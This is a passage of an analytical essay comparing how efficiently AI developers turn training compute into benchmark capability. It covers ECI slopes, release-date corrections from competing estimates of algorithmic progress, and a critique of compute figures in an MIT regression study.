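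The figure of 110 deserves little weight. Google's Gemma 2 family has only two models in the table, and their scores are 3.0 points apart with intervals more than six points wide, so the slope could be anywhere from below zero to about 12. If the slope were near zero, any gap in scores would correspond to an almost unlimited amount of compute.

The four Llama 2 models used for the slope don't lie on a straight line. The 34-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower than the 13-billion one despite using 2.6 times the compute. A line fitted through all four has a slope of 12.8, which raises the multiplier for the April pair from 3.4 to 4.4. Even the largest Llama 2 model used only a fifth of Scout's compute, so the slope comes from smaller training runs than the ones it is applied to.

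Llama 3.1 is a better match because its compute range includes both April models. Its slope is still uncertain, mainly because the interval for the 8-billion-parameter model runs from 104.6 to 121.0. Allowing for errors in the scores of the smallest and largest models, the slope could be anywhere from 5 to 17, which puts the multiplier between 3 and 57. The slope also depends on the small model's compute. Epoch AI gives 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for it but only 7.2 × 10²³ for Llama 3 8B, its predecessor of the same size. If the lower figure were right for both, the slope would be 7.9 and the multiplier 12.

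The slope in the *Rosetta Stone* analysis provides a check once it is converted to ECI points. *Rosetta Stone* estimates that capability rises by 0.168 units each time the natural logarithm of compute rises by one. A tenfold increase in compute adds 2.303 to the logarithm, so it raises capability by 0.387 units. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The two models are 20 points apart on the ECI, so one unit equals 23.8 ECI points, and a tenfold increase in compute adds 9.2 ECI points.

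That is very close to the 9.0 from Llama 3.1, but the agreement is partly a coincidence, because the 0.168 is an average over three families with different slopes. In ECI points, the slopes are 9.9 for the original LLaMA, 11.0 for Llama 2 and 6.6 for Llama 3.1. Epoch AI's later table gives 12.0, 15.4 and 9.0 for the same families when the slope is measured from the smallest model to the largest. With the *Rosetta Stone* slope for Llama 3.1 alone, Qwen3's multiplier over Scout would be 21. The researchers distrusted that slope because it was much flatter than the other two and they couldn't explain why. They had checked whether distillation was the cause, since it can flatten a family's slope by raising the scores of its small models, but as far as they knew, Meta had not distilled the smaller Llama 3.1 models.

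A slope of about 9 is therefore a reasonable central value, and 5 to 15 is a sensible range to try. A conclusion that holds for only one slope in that range is weak.

The conversion also assumes that a point means the same thing everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI designed the index so that a step from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the EA Forum, objects that such intervals follow from modelling assumptions. It compares them to IQ, where a step from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase in intelligence as one from 115 to 130.

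The objection affects the multiplier only if the size of a point varies along the scale. If Epoch AI doubled every distance on the index, the gap and the slope would both double and the multiplier would stay the same. But the Llama 3.1 slope comes from scores between 115 and 129, while the April gap lies between 131 and 140. If points are harder to gain in the higher range, the true multiplier is above 9.

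The April scores are also uncertain. Even with the slope fixed at 9.0, the intervals for Qwen3 and Scout give a multiplier of anywhere from about 2 to 45. There is good evidence that Alibaba got more from its compute than Meta did with Scout, but how much more is very uncertain.

One pair of models also can't separate a developer's efficiency from how well a particular model turned out, so the result doesn't establish how efficient Meta is. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on the same day as Scout, with the same number of active parameters but many more in total. Maverick took about half as much compute, 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and scored 2.5 points higher, which gives it a multiplier of about 3.5 over Scout. If Maverick represents Meta instead of Scout, Qwen3's multiplier falls from 9 to 2.5.

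### DeepSeek-V3 against earlier Western models

The original DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, was trained with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and has an ECI of 133.1. Two Western models trained with much more compute scored lower. Llama 3.1 405B scored 129.1 with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the first GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 126.0 with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. None of the three is a reasoning model, although DeepSeek-V3's training included outputs from one.

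Meta used 11.5 times as much compute to train Llama 3.1 405B as DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3, but DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.1 points higher. At the Llama 3.1 slope, that gap is equivalent to another factor of 2.8 in compute. Multiplying the two factors gives DeepSeek-V3 a multiplier of about 33 over Llama 3.1 405B. OpenAI used 6.4 times as much compute for GPT-4 as DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3, which scored 7.2 points higher. That gap is equivalent to a factor of 6.2, so the multiplier over GPT-4 is about 40. The average slope from the *Rosetta Stone* analysis gives nearly the same multipliers, 32 over Llama 3.1 405B and 38 over GPT-4, while the steeper Llama 2 slope gives 21 and 19.

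These multipliers are not adjusted for release date. DeepSeek released its model five months after Meta's and 21 months after OpenAI's, and better methods had become available in the meantime. The multipliers therefore don't show that DeepSeek was 33 times as efficient as Meta at the end of 2024.

The comparison with Llama 3.1 405B is more reliable than the April comparison because most of the multiplier comes from the difference in training compute, and both companies documented their compute well. If the two models were equally capable, DeepSeek's multiplier would still be 11.5. Given the possible errors in the scores, the actual multiplier is between about 8 and 130.

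The GPT-4 figure depends more on the index, and on which version of GPT-4 the analyst picks. The version OpenAI released in June 2023 has an ECI of 121.8, 4.2 points below the March version, though Epoch AI lists the same compute for both. Using the June version raises DeepSeek-V3's multiplier over GPT-4 from 40 to 115. The choice of DeepSeek-V3 version matters just as much. Using the March 2025 update, which Epoch AI also lists at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, raises the multiplier over Llama 3.1 405B from 33 to 92.

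### Similar scores from very different compute

Another way to look for efficiency differences is to compare the compute of models with similar scores. xAI's Grok 4 and the Thinking version of Qwen3-235B are reasoning models released 16 days apart in July 2025. Grok 4 has an ECI of 147.4 and Qwen3 has 145.8. But Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 104 times as much as Qwen3's.

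At the Llama 3.1 slope, Grok 4's lead of 1.6 points accounts for only a 1.5-fold difference in training compute, so Qwen3's multiplier over Grok 4 is about 69. The choice of slope hardly matters because the scores are so close. The Llama 2 slope gives a multiplier of 82, and even the doubtful Gemma 2 slope gives 44.

The compute estimates are the weak point of this comparison. Epoch AI labels its estimate for Grok 4 "speculative" and its estimate for Qwen3 "likely", the two less certain of its three grades. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the 90 percent range for the efficiency multiplier runs from about 1 to about 4,000, so the apparent gap is compatible with almost no difference in efficiency.

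Comparing OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with the March 2025 update of DeepSeek-V3 gives stronger evidence. Neither is a reasoning model, they came out less than a month apart, and they have almost the same ECI, 137.7 and 137.2. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, 115 times as much as DeepSeek's model. The multiplier is about 100, with a range of 8 to 1,300 because the compute estimates are uncertain. Targeted training could account for some of the multiplier. If DeepSeek's score were 5.1 points too high, as in the WeirdML example, the multiplier would fall to about 28.

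The most reliable pair gives a much smaller multiplier, 5.3. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, from September 2024, has an ECI of 129.4, just above the 129.1 of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released two months earlier. Alibaba used 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fifth of Meta's total. Epoch AI is confident in both compute figures, and neither model is a reasoning model.

Part of the difference between 5 and 100 comes from how the pairs were found. Searching a table of hundreds of models for pairs with equal scores and unequal compute tends to pick out cases where a compute estimate is wrong, a score is inflated or one model turned out unusually badly, so the largest multipliers found this way are likely to be overestimates.

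## Correcting the comparison for release date

DeepSeek-V3 was released 5 months after Llama 3.1 405B and 21 months after GPT-4. Over those periods, any competent developer could have made gains from newly published methods, better training text and stronger models that could generate more of that text. DeepSeek-V3's raw multipliers over the two earlier models include these gains. A later model therefore tends to look more efficient than an earlier one, even if its developer has no advantage over its rivals.

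To correct for this, an analyst divides the raw multiplier by the improvement that developers in general made between the two releases:

corrected multiplier = M / g^t

M is the raw multiplier, g is the yearly rate of algorithmic progress, and t is the gap between the releases in years. If methods improve threefold a year, they improve ninefold in two years, so a developer with a raw multiplier of 9 over a model released two years earlier has only kept pace. A corrected multiplier above 1 means the developer did better than expected for its release date, and below 1 means it did worse.

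Because t is an exponent, an error in g matters much more when the models were released far apart. Raising g from 3 to 6 makes the correction 1.3 times as large over 5 months but 3.4 times as large over 21 months. Published estimates of g differ by far more than a factor of two.

### Estimates of the yearly rate

The usual starting point is Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It fits an equation for loss in which parameters and training text both become more productive at a steady exponential rate, and finds that the pre-training compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2^(12/8), or 2.8, each year, which most people round to 3. The interval corresponds to 1.8 to 5.3 a year, but Epoch AI reports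 that a later recalculation with updated data widened it to 1.5 to 64. The study is best read as an estimate of past progress, since its data end in 2023 and it leaves out post-training.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* replaces loss with the capability scale behind the ECI. Its equation is

C = k · ln F + b

where C is capability, F is training compute, k is the slope taken from the Llama families, and b is the quality of the method. A model with a higher b has more capability for the same compute. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 units a year. Dividing by k converts this into compute, and e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. In ECI terms, a frontier developer that never increased its compute would still have gained about 7 points a year.

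The central estimate of 6 has a range of 1 to 50, mostly because k is so uncertain. The rate is 5 with the slope of the original LLaMA family, 4 with Llama 2's, and 20 with Llama 3.1's. When the researchers tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also found a factor of about 3 a year, but for the cost of running a trained model. They combined token prices from April 2024 to October 2025 with the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark to estimate how fast the price of a given score fell. At the frontier, it fell 5- to 10-fold a year. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked only at models whose parameters anyone can download, because competition between hosting companies keeps the markup on these low. They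 then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a factor of about 3 a year.

This rate can't be used to correct a comparison of training compute, because a small model trained on much more text takes little compute to run but can still take a lot to train.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, in Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher measured catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model has already reached. He used models from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI's compute estimates, and an index from the firm Artificial Analysis that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a series of score levels, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any model before them. The median rate was 16×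 per year, and a mean that gave more weight to the levels he trusted most was about 60× per year.

| Source | What falls each year | Models | Central rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2024) | Pre-training compute for a given loss | 231 models, 2012–2023 | about 3 | 1.8–5.3 |
| *Rosetta Stone* | Training compute for a given capability | Frontier models, excluding distilled ones | 6 | 1–50 |
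| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a model at a given score, after removing hardware gains | Downloadable models, 2024–2025 | about 3 | 1.7–31 across score bands (full price fall, all models) |
| MIRI | Least training compute that reaches a score already reached | 2023–2025 | 16 or 60 | 2–200 (80 percent interval around the author's own guess of 20) |

Followers probably catch up faster than the frontier advances, because they can train on the leader's outputs and already know the goal is possible. Scher counts distilled models for this reason, while the main *Rosetta Stone* estimate leaves them out. The choice of method also affects the estimate. As a check, *Rosetta Stone* also tracked the compute of successive models within narrow bands of capability, much as Scher did, and got a median factor of 10 a year, with individual bands ranging from 2 to 400.

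Policy papers often quote these rates as if they were interchangeable. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a factor of 3 to 60 a year for the fall in compute needed to reach a given capability, with a pre-training rate at one end of the range and a catch-up rate at the other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a factor of 2 to 6, from a single 2024 study. A regulator who wants to know when a smaller developer could reproduce an existing model needs a catch-up rate, while someone comparing two developers needs to know how fast methods improved for developers in general.

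### The dispute over the 60-fold figure

A critic of the MIRI analysis objected that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, produced most of the result. The critic thought their developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When an inefficient model is the first to reach a score, the next developer to reach it will probably need much less compute, so the fitted line drops steeply even if methods have hardly changed. The critic expected the rate to fall back towards earlier estimates once these two models were removed from the analysis.

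Grok 3 shows how this can happen. It was the first model in the data to score 45, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with roughly a tenth of the estimated compute. Training methods didn't improve tenfold in that week, but the fitted rate of improvement at that level was about 30,000-fold a year. In a more extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute, which extrapolates to a 5¹²-fold, or 240-million-fold, improvement a year.

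Scher reran the analysis without Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. The weighted mean fell from 57 (which he had rounded to 60) to 44, and the median stayed at 16. He also pointed out that neither model is on the line at score levels of 30, 35 and 40, where the rates were 17, 26 and 16. The critic accepted that the claim about the two models was wrong.

The weighted mean is still unreliable after the rerun. Even without Grok 3, the rates at individual levels run from about 2 to about 3,000, so the mean depends heavily on how much weight each level gets. The median is a better summary because a few extreme levels barely affect it. It was 13 when Scher used only the compute estimates that Epoch AI labels "confident".

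The critic had also argued that the rate of catching up with an inefficient model shouldn't be averaged with the rate of catching up with an efficient one. Scher's results support this. GPT-4 was the first model in his data to reach a score of 20, and the compute needed for that score then fell 8.6-fold a year. Llama 3.1 405B was the first to reach 25, and the compute needed for that score fell 210-fold a year. Leaving out the model that most affects the second rate still gives about 50-fold a year.

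Scher and the critic ended up with similar forecasts. Scher expected the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to fall 20-fold over the following year, and the critic expected a 13-fold fall. The critic added that even a 13-fold fall would overstate real progress, because newer models are tuned more closely to benchmarks and more of them reason at length before answering. Both thought that 3-fold a year was too low for catch-up. A rate of 10- to 20-fold a year seems a fair reading of the evidence for 2023 to 2025, while 60-fold seems too high.

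### Problems with using a single rate

Any fixed value of g implies that progress compounds evenly from year to year. Steven Byrnes, an outsider who has never trained a language model, disputes this in his essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He thinks it is a coincidence that three estimates seem to agree: Epoch AI's halving time of 8 months, Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year, and the threefold rate in *The Price of Progress*.

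In his account, Epoch AI's rate mostly reflects two one-off changes whose benefits grow as models get bigger. These were the switch to the transformer and the 2022 "Chinchilla" correction, which changed how developers divide compute between parameters and training text. He suspects that Amodei's figure includes savings that also appear in estimates of hardware growth, and he attributes the fall in running costs mainly to distilling large models into small ones. He guesses that, apart from the two one-off changes, better architectures and learning algorithms have contributed less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30 percent a year.

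Byrnes relies on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which extrapolates from small training experiments. It attributes 88 percent of its estimated gains between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the same two changes. Unlike Byrnes, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the similar rates for training and running models as two measurements of the same thing and pools them. Byrnes has the better argument, since the costs of training and running models can change separately.

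Byrnes tests his account on nanochat, a program for training a small language model. It matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 for $73, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000. The cost therefore fell 600-fold in seven years, or halved every 9 months, which is similar to Epoch AI's rate. But Byrnes suggests that the saving could consist of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from engineering optimisations, 5 from better learning algorithms and 8 from better data. On that breakdown, only the algorithms and data reduce the number of operations, together by a factor of 40, or about 1.7 per year. The breakdown is a guess and concerns a tiny model, but it shows how cost can fall much faster than the FLOP needed for training.

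Anson Ho, who led both of the Epoch AI studies, has a best guess that efficiency improves by a factor of 10 a year, including post-training, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds that hard to reconcile with how similar the two designs are, and thinks better data explains much of the gain.

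If progress comes in jumps, the correction should include only the improvements that arrived between the two releases. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction were both public before March 2023, so OpenAI could have used them for GPT-4, and DeepSeek gained no advantage from them by releasing later. An average rate for 2012 to 2023 includes both, which inflates the correction, but it leaves out the gains from post-training, which has the opposite effect. It isn't clear which error is larger.

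Estimates of g have a further problem, which comes from the differences between developers that the correction is supposed to reveal. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows it with a simplified version of the 2024 study's equation:

ln L = ln B − β · ln D − β_year · (Y − Y₀) − β · ε

L is loss, B is a constant, D is the amount of training text, Y is the year and Y₀ is a reference year. β measures how much adding text lowers loss, and β_year measures how much loss falls each year for other reasons. The rate of progress is β_year / β. The last term, ε, is how good a developer's methods are compared with those of others in the same year. Nobody observes ε, and the original study left it out.

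Leaving ε out does no harm if it is unrelated to D. But a developer with excellent methods may be able to beat its rivals with less text. If so, good models will often have modest amounts of training text, and the fit will understate how useful text is, making β too small. Because β is in the denominator, the estimated rate of progress will then be too high. If the best developers also use the most text, the estimated rate will be too low. In one of Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45 percent a year was estimated as 93 percent when the correlation between ε and the logarithm of D was −0.5, and as 16.5 percent when it was +0.5.

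Some evidence suggests that the real error is large. Experiments that vary the amount of text while keeping the method fixed put β at about 0.37, but the 2024 study's estimate was about 0.04. As a first approximation, the study would have overstated progress about ninefold on a logarithmic scale, and the true g would be only about 1.1 a year. Whitfill warns that the two figures could differ for many other reasons, and the 2024 study attributes the discrepancy to the size of the models in its data. Even so, Ho has described the criticism as potentially devastating to his estimate.

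One remedy is to estimate shared progress and developer differences together, as *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* does. It finds that shared progress raised efficiency by a factor of 7.5 over the whole sample period, while developers differed by a factor of up to 61.

### DeepSeek-V3 after the correction

Without a correction, DeepSeek-V3 has a multiplier of about 33 over Llama 3.1 405B and about 40 over GPT-4. The table shows these multipliers divided by g^t, where t is the time between releases, which is 5/12 of a year for Llama and 21/12 for GPT-4.

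| Yearly rate g | Where the rate comes from | Left over Llama 3.1 405B | Left over GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Epoch AI (2024) | 21 | 5.8 |
| 6 | *Rosetta Stone* | 16 | 1.7 |
| 10 | Ho's best guess | 13 | 0.7 |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 10 | 0.3 |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted mean | 6 | 0.03 |

DeepSeek's lead over Meta remains at every rate in the table. Their models were released only 5 months apart, so methods would have had to improve more than 4,000-fold a year to account for the whole lead. The raw multiplier of 33 is uncertain, with a range of about 8 to 130, but even a multiplier of 8 would leave DeepSeek ahead by a factor of 1.5 at the highest rate.

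The comparison with GPT-4 depends almost entirely on g. If g is 3 a year, DeepSeek was nearly six times as efficient as the trend from GPT-4 would predict. If g is 6, it was less than twice as efficient, and if g is above about 8, it had no advantage. Amodei's guess of fourfold a year would make DeepSeek 3.5 times as efficient as the trend predicts, although his figure concerns cost as well as operations.

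A rate of 6 is probably the most suitable for this comparison. It comes from the same kind of capability scale as the raw multiplier, and from models at the frontier. A rate of 3 leaves out post-training, which benchmark scores reflect. Catch-up rates overcorrect because they follow the most efficient model at each score level, and some of those models, including DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, are DeepSeek's own. Dividing by such a rate removes part of the advantage the analyst is trying to measure.

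The same comparison can be made in ECI points. With GPT-4's compute and 21 months of typical progress, a model should have scored about 12 points more than GPT-4's 126.0. DeepSeek used less than a sixth of GPT-4's compute, which should have lowered its score by about 7 points. The expected score is therefore about 131, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1. The 2-point difference is well within the uncertainty of most ECI scores.

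An analyst also has to use the same slope for the raw multiplier and for g, because a flatter slope increases both. With the *Rosetta Stone* slope for Llama 2, the raw multiplier over GPT-4 is 29 and g is 4, which leaves a multiplier of 2.5 after correcting for release date. With its slope for Llama 3.1, the raw multiplier is 79 and g is 20, which leaves 0.4. Combining the raw multiplier of 79 with a g of 4 would give 7, which is wrong because the two figures come from different slopes.

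The GPT-4 result also depends on which version of GPT-4 is used. Against the June 2023 version, DeepSeek-V3's raw multiplier is 115 and the gap between release dates is only 18 months. Correcting for release date at a factor of 6 per year leaves a factor of about 8 instead of 1.7.

DeepSeek's corrected lead is much larger over Llama 3.1 405B than over GPT-4, mainly because Meta's model was inefficient for its release date. Meta released it 16 months after GPT-4, so if efficiency improves 6-fold a year, its methods should have been about 11 times as efficient as OpenAI's had been. They were only 1.2 times as efficient, about a ninth of what the trend from GPT-4 predicts. DeepSeek's methods were 1.7 times as efficient as the trend predicts, and the two gaps together account for its corrected lead of 16 over Meta. GPT-4 may have been unusually efficient for early 2023, in which case the trend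 line starts too high and makes Meta and DeepSeek look less efficient for their dates than they were.

A third comparison is with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which came out three months before DeepSeek-V3, scored 3.7 points lower and used 2.4 times as much compute. DeepSeek's raw multiplier over it is about 6. Because the models came out so close together, the corrected multiplier depends little on g. It is 4.6 if g is 3, 3.9 if g is 6, and still 2.2 if g is 60.

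Assuming the same sixfold efficiency gain per year, DeepSeek was 16 times as efficient as Meta, 4 times as efficient as Alibaba, and less than twice as efficient as the trend from GPT-4. A writer can therefore make DeepSeek look exceptional by comparing it with Llama 3.1 405B, or ordinary by comparing it with the original GPT-4. Correcting for release date removes the advantage of coming later, but we need models from many developers to tell whether the one chosen for comparison was typical of its time.

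## Estimating each developer's efficiency from many models

An analyst can estimate how well each developer's models perform for their compute and release date by fitting one equation to hundreds of models. This avoids having to choose a single rival for comparison. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, by three researchers at MIT, fits such an equation to 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

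The researchers measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. Most scores come from a public leaderboard for open models, and the researchers added scores for closed models from other sources. They estimated compute by counting operations. They left out reasoning models because the data don't include the compute these models use when answering.

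### From test scores to compute multipliers

A test score can't rise above 100 percent, so it can't keep rising in a straight line as compute grows. The researchers therefore adjusted each score for random guessing and converted it to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. A score of 50 percent becomes 0, 73 percent becomes 1, and 27 percent becomes −1. This is the S-shaped curve of the ECI read backwards. The equation is

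ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β · log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

where y is the adjusted score, C is training compute and β₀ is a constant. β is the gain in log-odds from ten times the compute. δ depends on when the model came out and ν on who made it. ε is whatever remains, which the researchers treat as specific to the model.

δ and ν are fixed effects, meaning that the equation adds the same amount to every model in a group. Ten well-known developers each have their own ν. All other developers share three values, one each for those whose models are small, medium and large on average. The group with small models is the reference, so its ν is zero and every other developer effect is measured against it. The researchers also divided the sample into three release periods of nine to twelve months, with the earliest as the reference.

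The estimated β is 0.789. At that value, ten times the compute would raise the expected score of Llama 2 70B, which scored 30 percent, to 49 percent. The same increase would raise the expected score of GPT-4.5, which scored 85 percent, only to 92 percent.

To turn a developer effect into a multiplier, we can ask how much extra compute would have raised the score by the same amount. If the developer's methods are worth a factor M in compute, then

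β · log₁₀(M · C) = β · log₁₀(C) + ν

The left side equals β · log₁₀(M) + β · log₁₀(C), so β · log₁₀(M) = ν, and

M = 10^(ν/β)

Microsoft's effect is 1.407. Dividing it by 0.789 gives 1.783, and 10^1.783 is about 60, so a small developer would have needed about 60 times Microsoft's compute to get the same score. DeepSeek's effect is 0.282, and the same calculation gives 10^0.357, or about 2.3 times.

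The formula also works for release periods. The effect of the latest period is 0.692, so shared progress was worth a factor of 7.5 between the earliest period and the latest. That is a factor of about 3.5 a year, measured between the midpoints of the two periods, which is close to Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for pre-training. But the middle period already has an effect of 0.702, so the regression shows no shared progress after the middle of 2024. This may be partly because the leaderboard records when someone uploaded a model, so a new version of an old model counts as a recent release.

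### Ten developers compared

The table converts all ten developer effects into multipliers over small developers. The ranges cover 1.96 standard errors on either side of each effect, with β fixed at 0.789.

| Developer | Effect (log-odds) | Compute multiplier | Approximate 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 61 | 41–92 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 60 | 37–99 |
| 01.AI | 1.071 | 23 | 9–57 |
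| xAI | 0.890 | 13 | 0.2–950 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 10 | 0.2–550 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 9 | 0.2–380 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.667 | 7 | 2–22 |
| Google | 0.627 | 6 | 2–19 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 4.8 | 1.0–23 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 2.3 | 0.6–8 |

Five of the ten ranges include 1, though Meta's barely does. For those five, the data can't rule out that the company was no more efficient than a small developer. These companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which train some of the largest models and whose compute is the hardest to estimate.

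The true uncertainty is greater, because β is also an estimate, with a standard error of 0.192. Microsoft's effect of 1.407 would convert to a multiplier of 27 if β were one standard error higher and 227 if it were one standard error lower. This range somewhat overstates the uncertainty, since a different β would also change the estimated effects.

DeepSeek surprisingly ranks last on these figures, at about half Meta's efficiency. In the comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, it was 16 times as efficient as Meta after the correction for release date. The two methods don't measure quite the same thing, since the regression averages over all of a developer's models in the sample, but part of the conflict comes from a mistake in the compute figures.

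The study estimates DeepSeek-V3's training compute at 10^25.8 FLOP (about 6 × 10²⁵). This is the figure you get by using total instead of active parameters, and it is about 18 times too high. One of the study's sources for large models, LifeArchitect.ai's *Models Table*, may have contributed to the error. This online list of more than 700 language models gives total parameters for mixture-of-experts models and lists DeepSeek-V3 at 685 billion.

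Overstating a developer's compute makes the developer look less efficient. If the count for every DeepSeek model in the sample were 18 times too high, correcting it would raise the company's multiplier from 2.3 to about 41. The real correction is smaller, because DeepSeek has also released dense models, whose counts need no change. Other developers' mixture-of-experts models would need correcting too, which would change β. DeepSeek's low rank is therefore not good evidence that it was inefficient.

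### How much of the frontier is compute

The study's best-known finding is that compute accounts for 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a short article from the researchers' own group, repeats it. The underlying figures are 77 percent for Llama 2 70B, the top-scoring model in the earliest period, and 88 percent for GPT-4.5, the top-scoring model in the latest period.

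To calculate such a share, the researchers add up the parts of a model's log-odds that come from compute, release period, developer and the model itself. The result depends on the level of compute they start counting from. The published coefficients reproduce both shares if the count starts at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, a tiny training run. If it started at 10²² FLOP, compute's share would be about 52 percent for Llama 2 70B and 81 percent for GPT-4.5.

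The change from one model to the other doesn't depend on a starting point. The score rose from 30.2 to 84.6 percent, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. The study estimates that training compute rose about 5,000-fold, which alone would have added 2.9. By this estimate, the score rose less than the added compute would predict, and GPT-4.5 was inefficient compared with OpenAI's other models.

However, the study's figure for GPT-4.5's training compute is 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP (10^27.6), about ten times Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁶. With the 5.4 trillion parameters listed in the *Models Table*, that much compute implies about 120 trillion tokens of training text, roughly eight times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

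The higher figure is very unlikely given the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Even with the most chips, the longest run and every chip constantly at its full 16-bit speed, the total would be 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about a third of the study's figure. At a realistic utilisation of 30 to 50 percent, the total would be 0.9 to 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a range that includes Epoch AI's estimate.

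With Epoch AI's estimate, compute rose about 450-fold between the two models instead of 5,000-fold. If β stays at 0.789, the increase adds 2.1 in log-odds, or about four-fifths of the improvement. Compute's share of GPT-4.5's performance falls from 88 to about 79 percent, almost the same as Llama 2 70B's. GPT-4.5 is also nearly three times as efficient as OpenAI's average model of the time, instead of a quarter as efficient. Compute is still the largest factor, but there is little sign that it became more important over time.

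The researchers acknowledge that their figures for closed models are uncertain, and they repeat the analysis without the 16 models whose compute they took from LifeArchitect.ai. This is the right check, and they report that scale still dominates. But without those models, the top scorer in the latest period is DeepSeek-V3, so the check relies on the other mistaken count.

DeepSeek-V3 scored 73.2 percent, a gain of 1.8 in log-odds over Llama 2 70B. The study attributes 1.5 of this gain to compute. (The table reporting this has an error, since it gives the total gain as 2.5 but its parts add up to 1.2.) If compute is calculated from active parameters, DeepSeek used only about four times as much as Meta did for Llama 2 70B. At the same β, that is worth about 0.5, or roughly a quarter of the gain.

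Whether scale dominates at the frontier therefore depends on the model chosen to represent it. Scale dominates for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained with an enormous amount of compute, but not for DeepSeek-V3, which nearly matched the leading models with much less. Because DeepSeek-V3 is unusually efficient, a quarter is probably too low for frontier models in general, but the 80 to 90 percent figure doesn't hold for all of them.

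### Why large multipliers explain little of the variation

Across all 809 models, the study attributes 32 percent of the variation in log-odds to compute, 14 percent to the developer and about 7 percent to the release period. The remaining 47 percent is specific to individual models.

The researchers obtained these shares with a Shapley decomposition, a method for dividing credit among factors that overlap. Suppose, for illustration, that compute alone explains 40 percent of the variation, the developer alone explains 30 percent, and the two together explain 50 percent. They overlap because some developers use more compute than others. If we add compute to the equation first, it gets 40 points and the developer gets the remaining 10. If we add the developer first, it gets 30 points and compute gets the remaining 20. The Shapley method averages each factor's credit over every possible order,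 so compute gets 30 points and the developer gets 20.

A 60-fold multiplier is compatible with a developer share of 14 percent because the multiplier compares two developers, while the share describes variation across the whole sample and depends on how many models each developer made. Suppose Microsoft had made 5 percent of the models and every other developer had the same efficiency. Its effect of 1.407 would then produce a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 × 1.407², or about 0.09. Compute differs by a factor of 1,321 between the 5th and 95th percentiles. If it follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, those differences produce a variance of about 0.56, six times as much, so Microsoft's large advantage would explain little of the variation across the sample.

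The 14 percent probably underestimates how much developers matter. Only 122 of the 809 models come from the ten named developers. The other 687 share three developer effects, so most of the differences among the companies, universities and hobbyists that made them are attributed to individual models rather than to developers.

The sample also contains fewer independent training runs than it seems to. The researchers found training token counts for 211 base models, and 770 of the leaderboard entries are those models or versions fine-tuned from them. They gave each fine-tuned version the token count of its base model. If a hobbyist fine-tunes a Llama model, the resulting entry includes Meta's compute and benefits from Meta's methods. This blurs the differences between developers, including the difference between Meta and the small developers that serve as the reference. It also makes the estimates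 look more precise than they are, because the researchers allow for related errors among one developer's models but not among different developers' versions of the same base model.

Developer differences explain more of the variation when the analysis includes only the ten named developers. The study's highest figure is 34 percent, compared with 14 to 18 percent in its introduction. It comes from one of two groups of 61 models, which the researchers made by splitting the 122 models at the median amount of compute. Much of that 34 percent could be due to chance because the group is so small. Even if the developers didn't really differ, nine developer effects would be expected to explain about 15 percent of the variation among 61 models, compared with 1 or 2 percent among 809.

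### How much one developer's models differ

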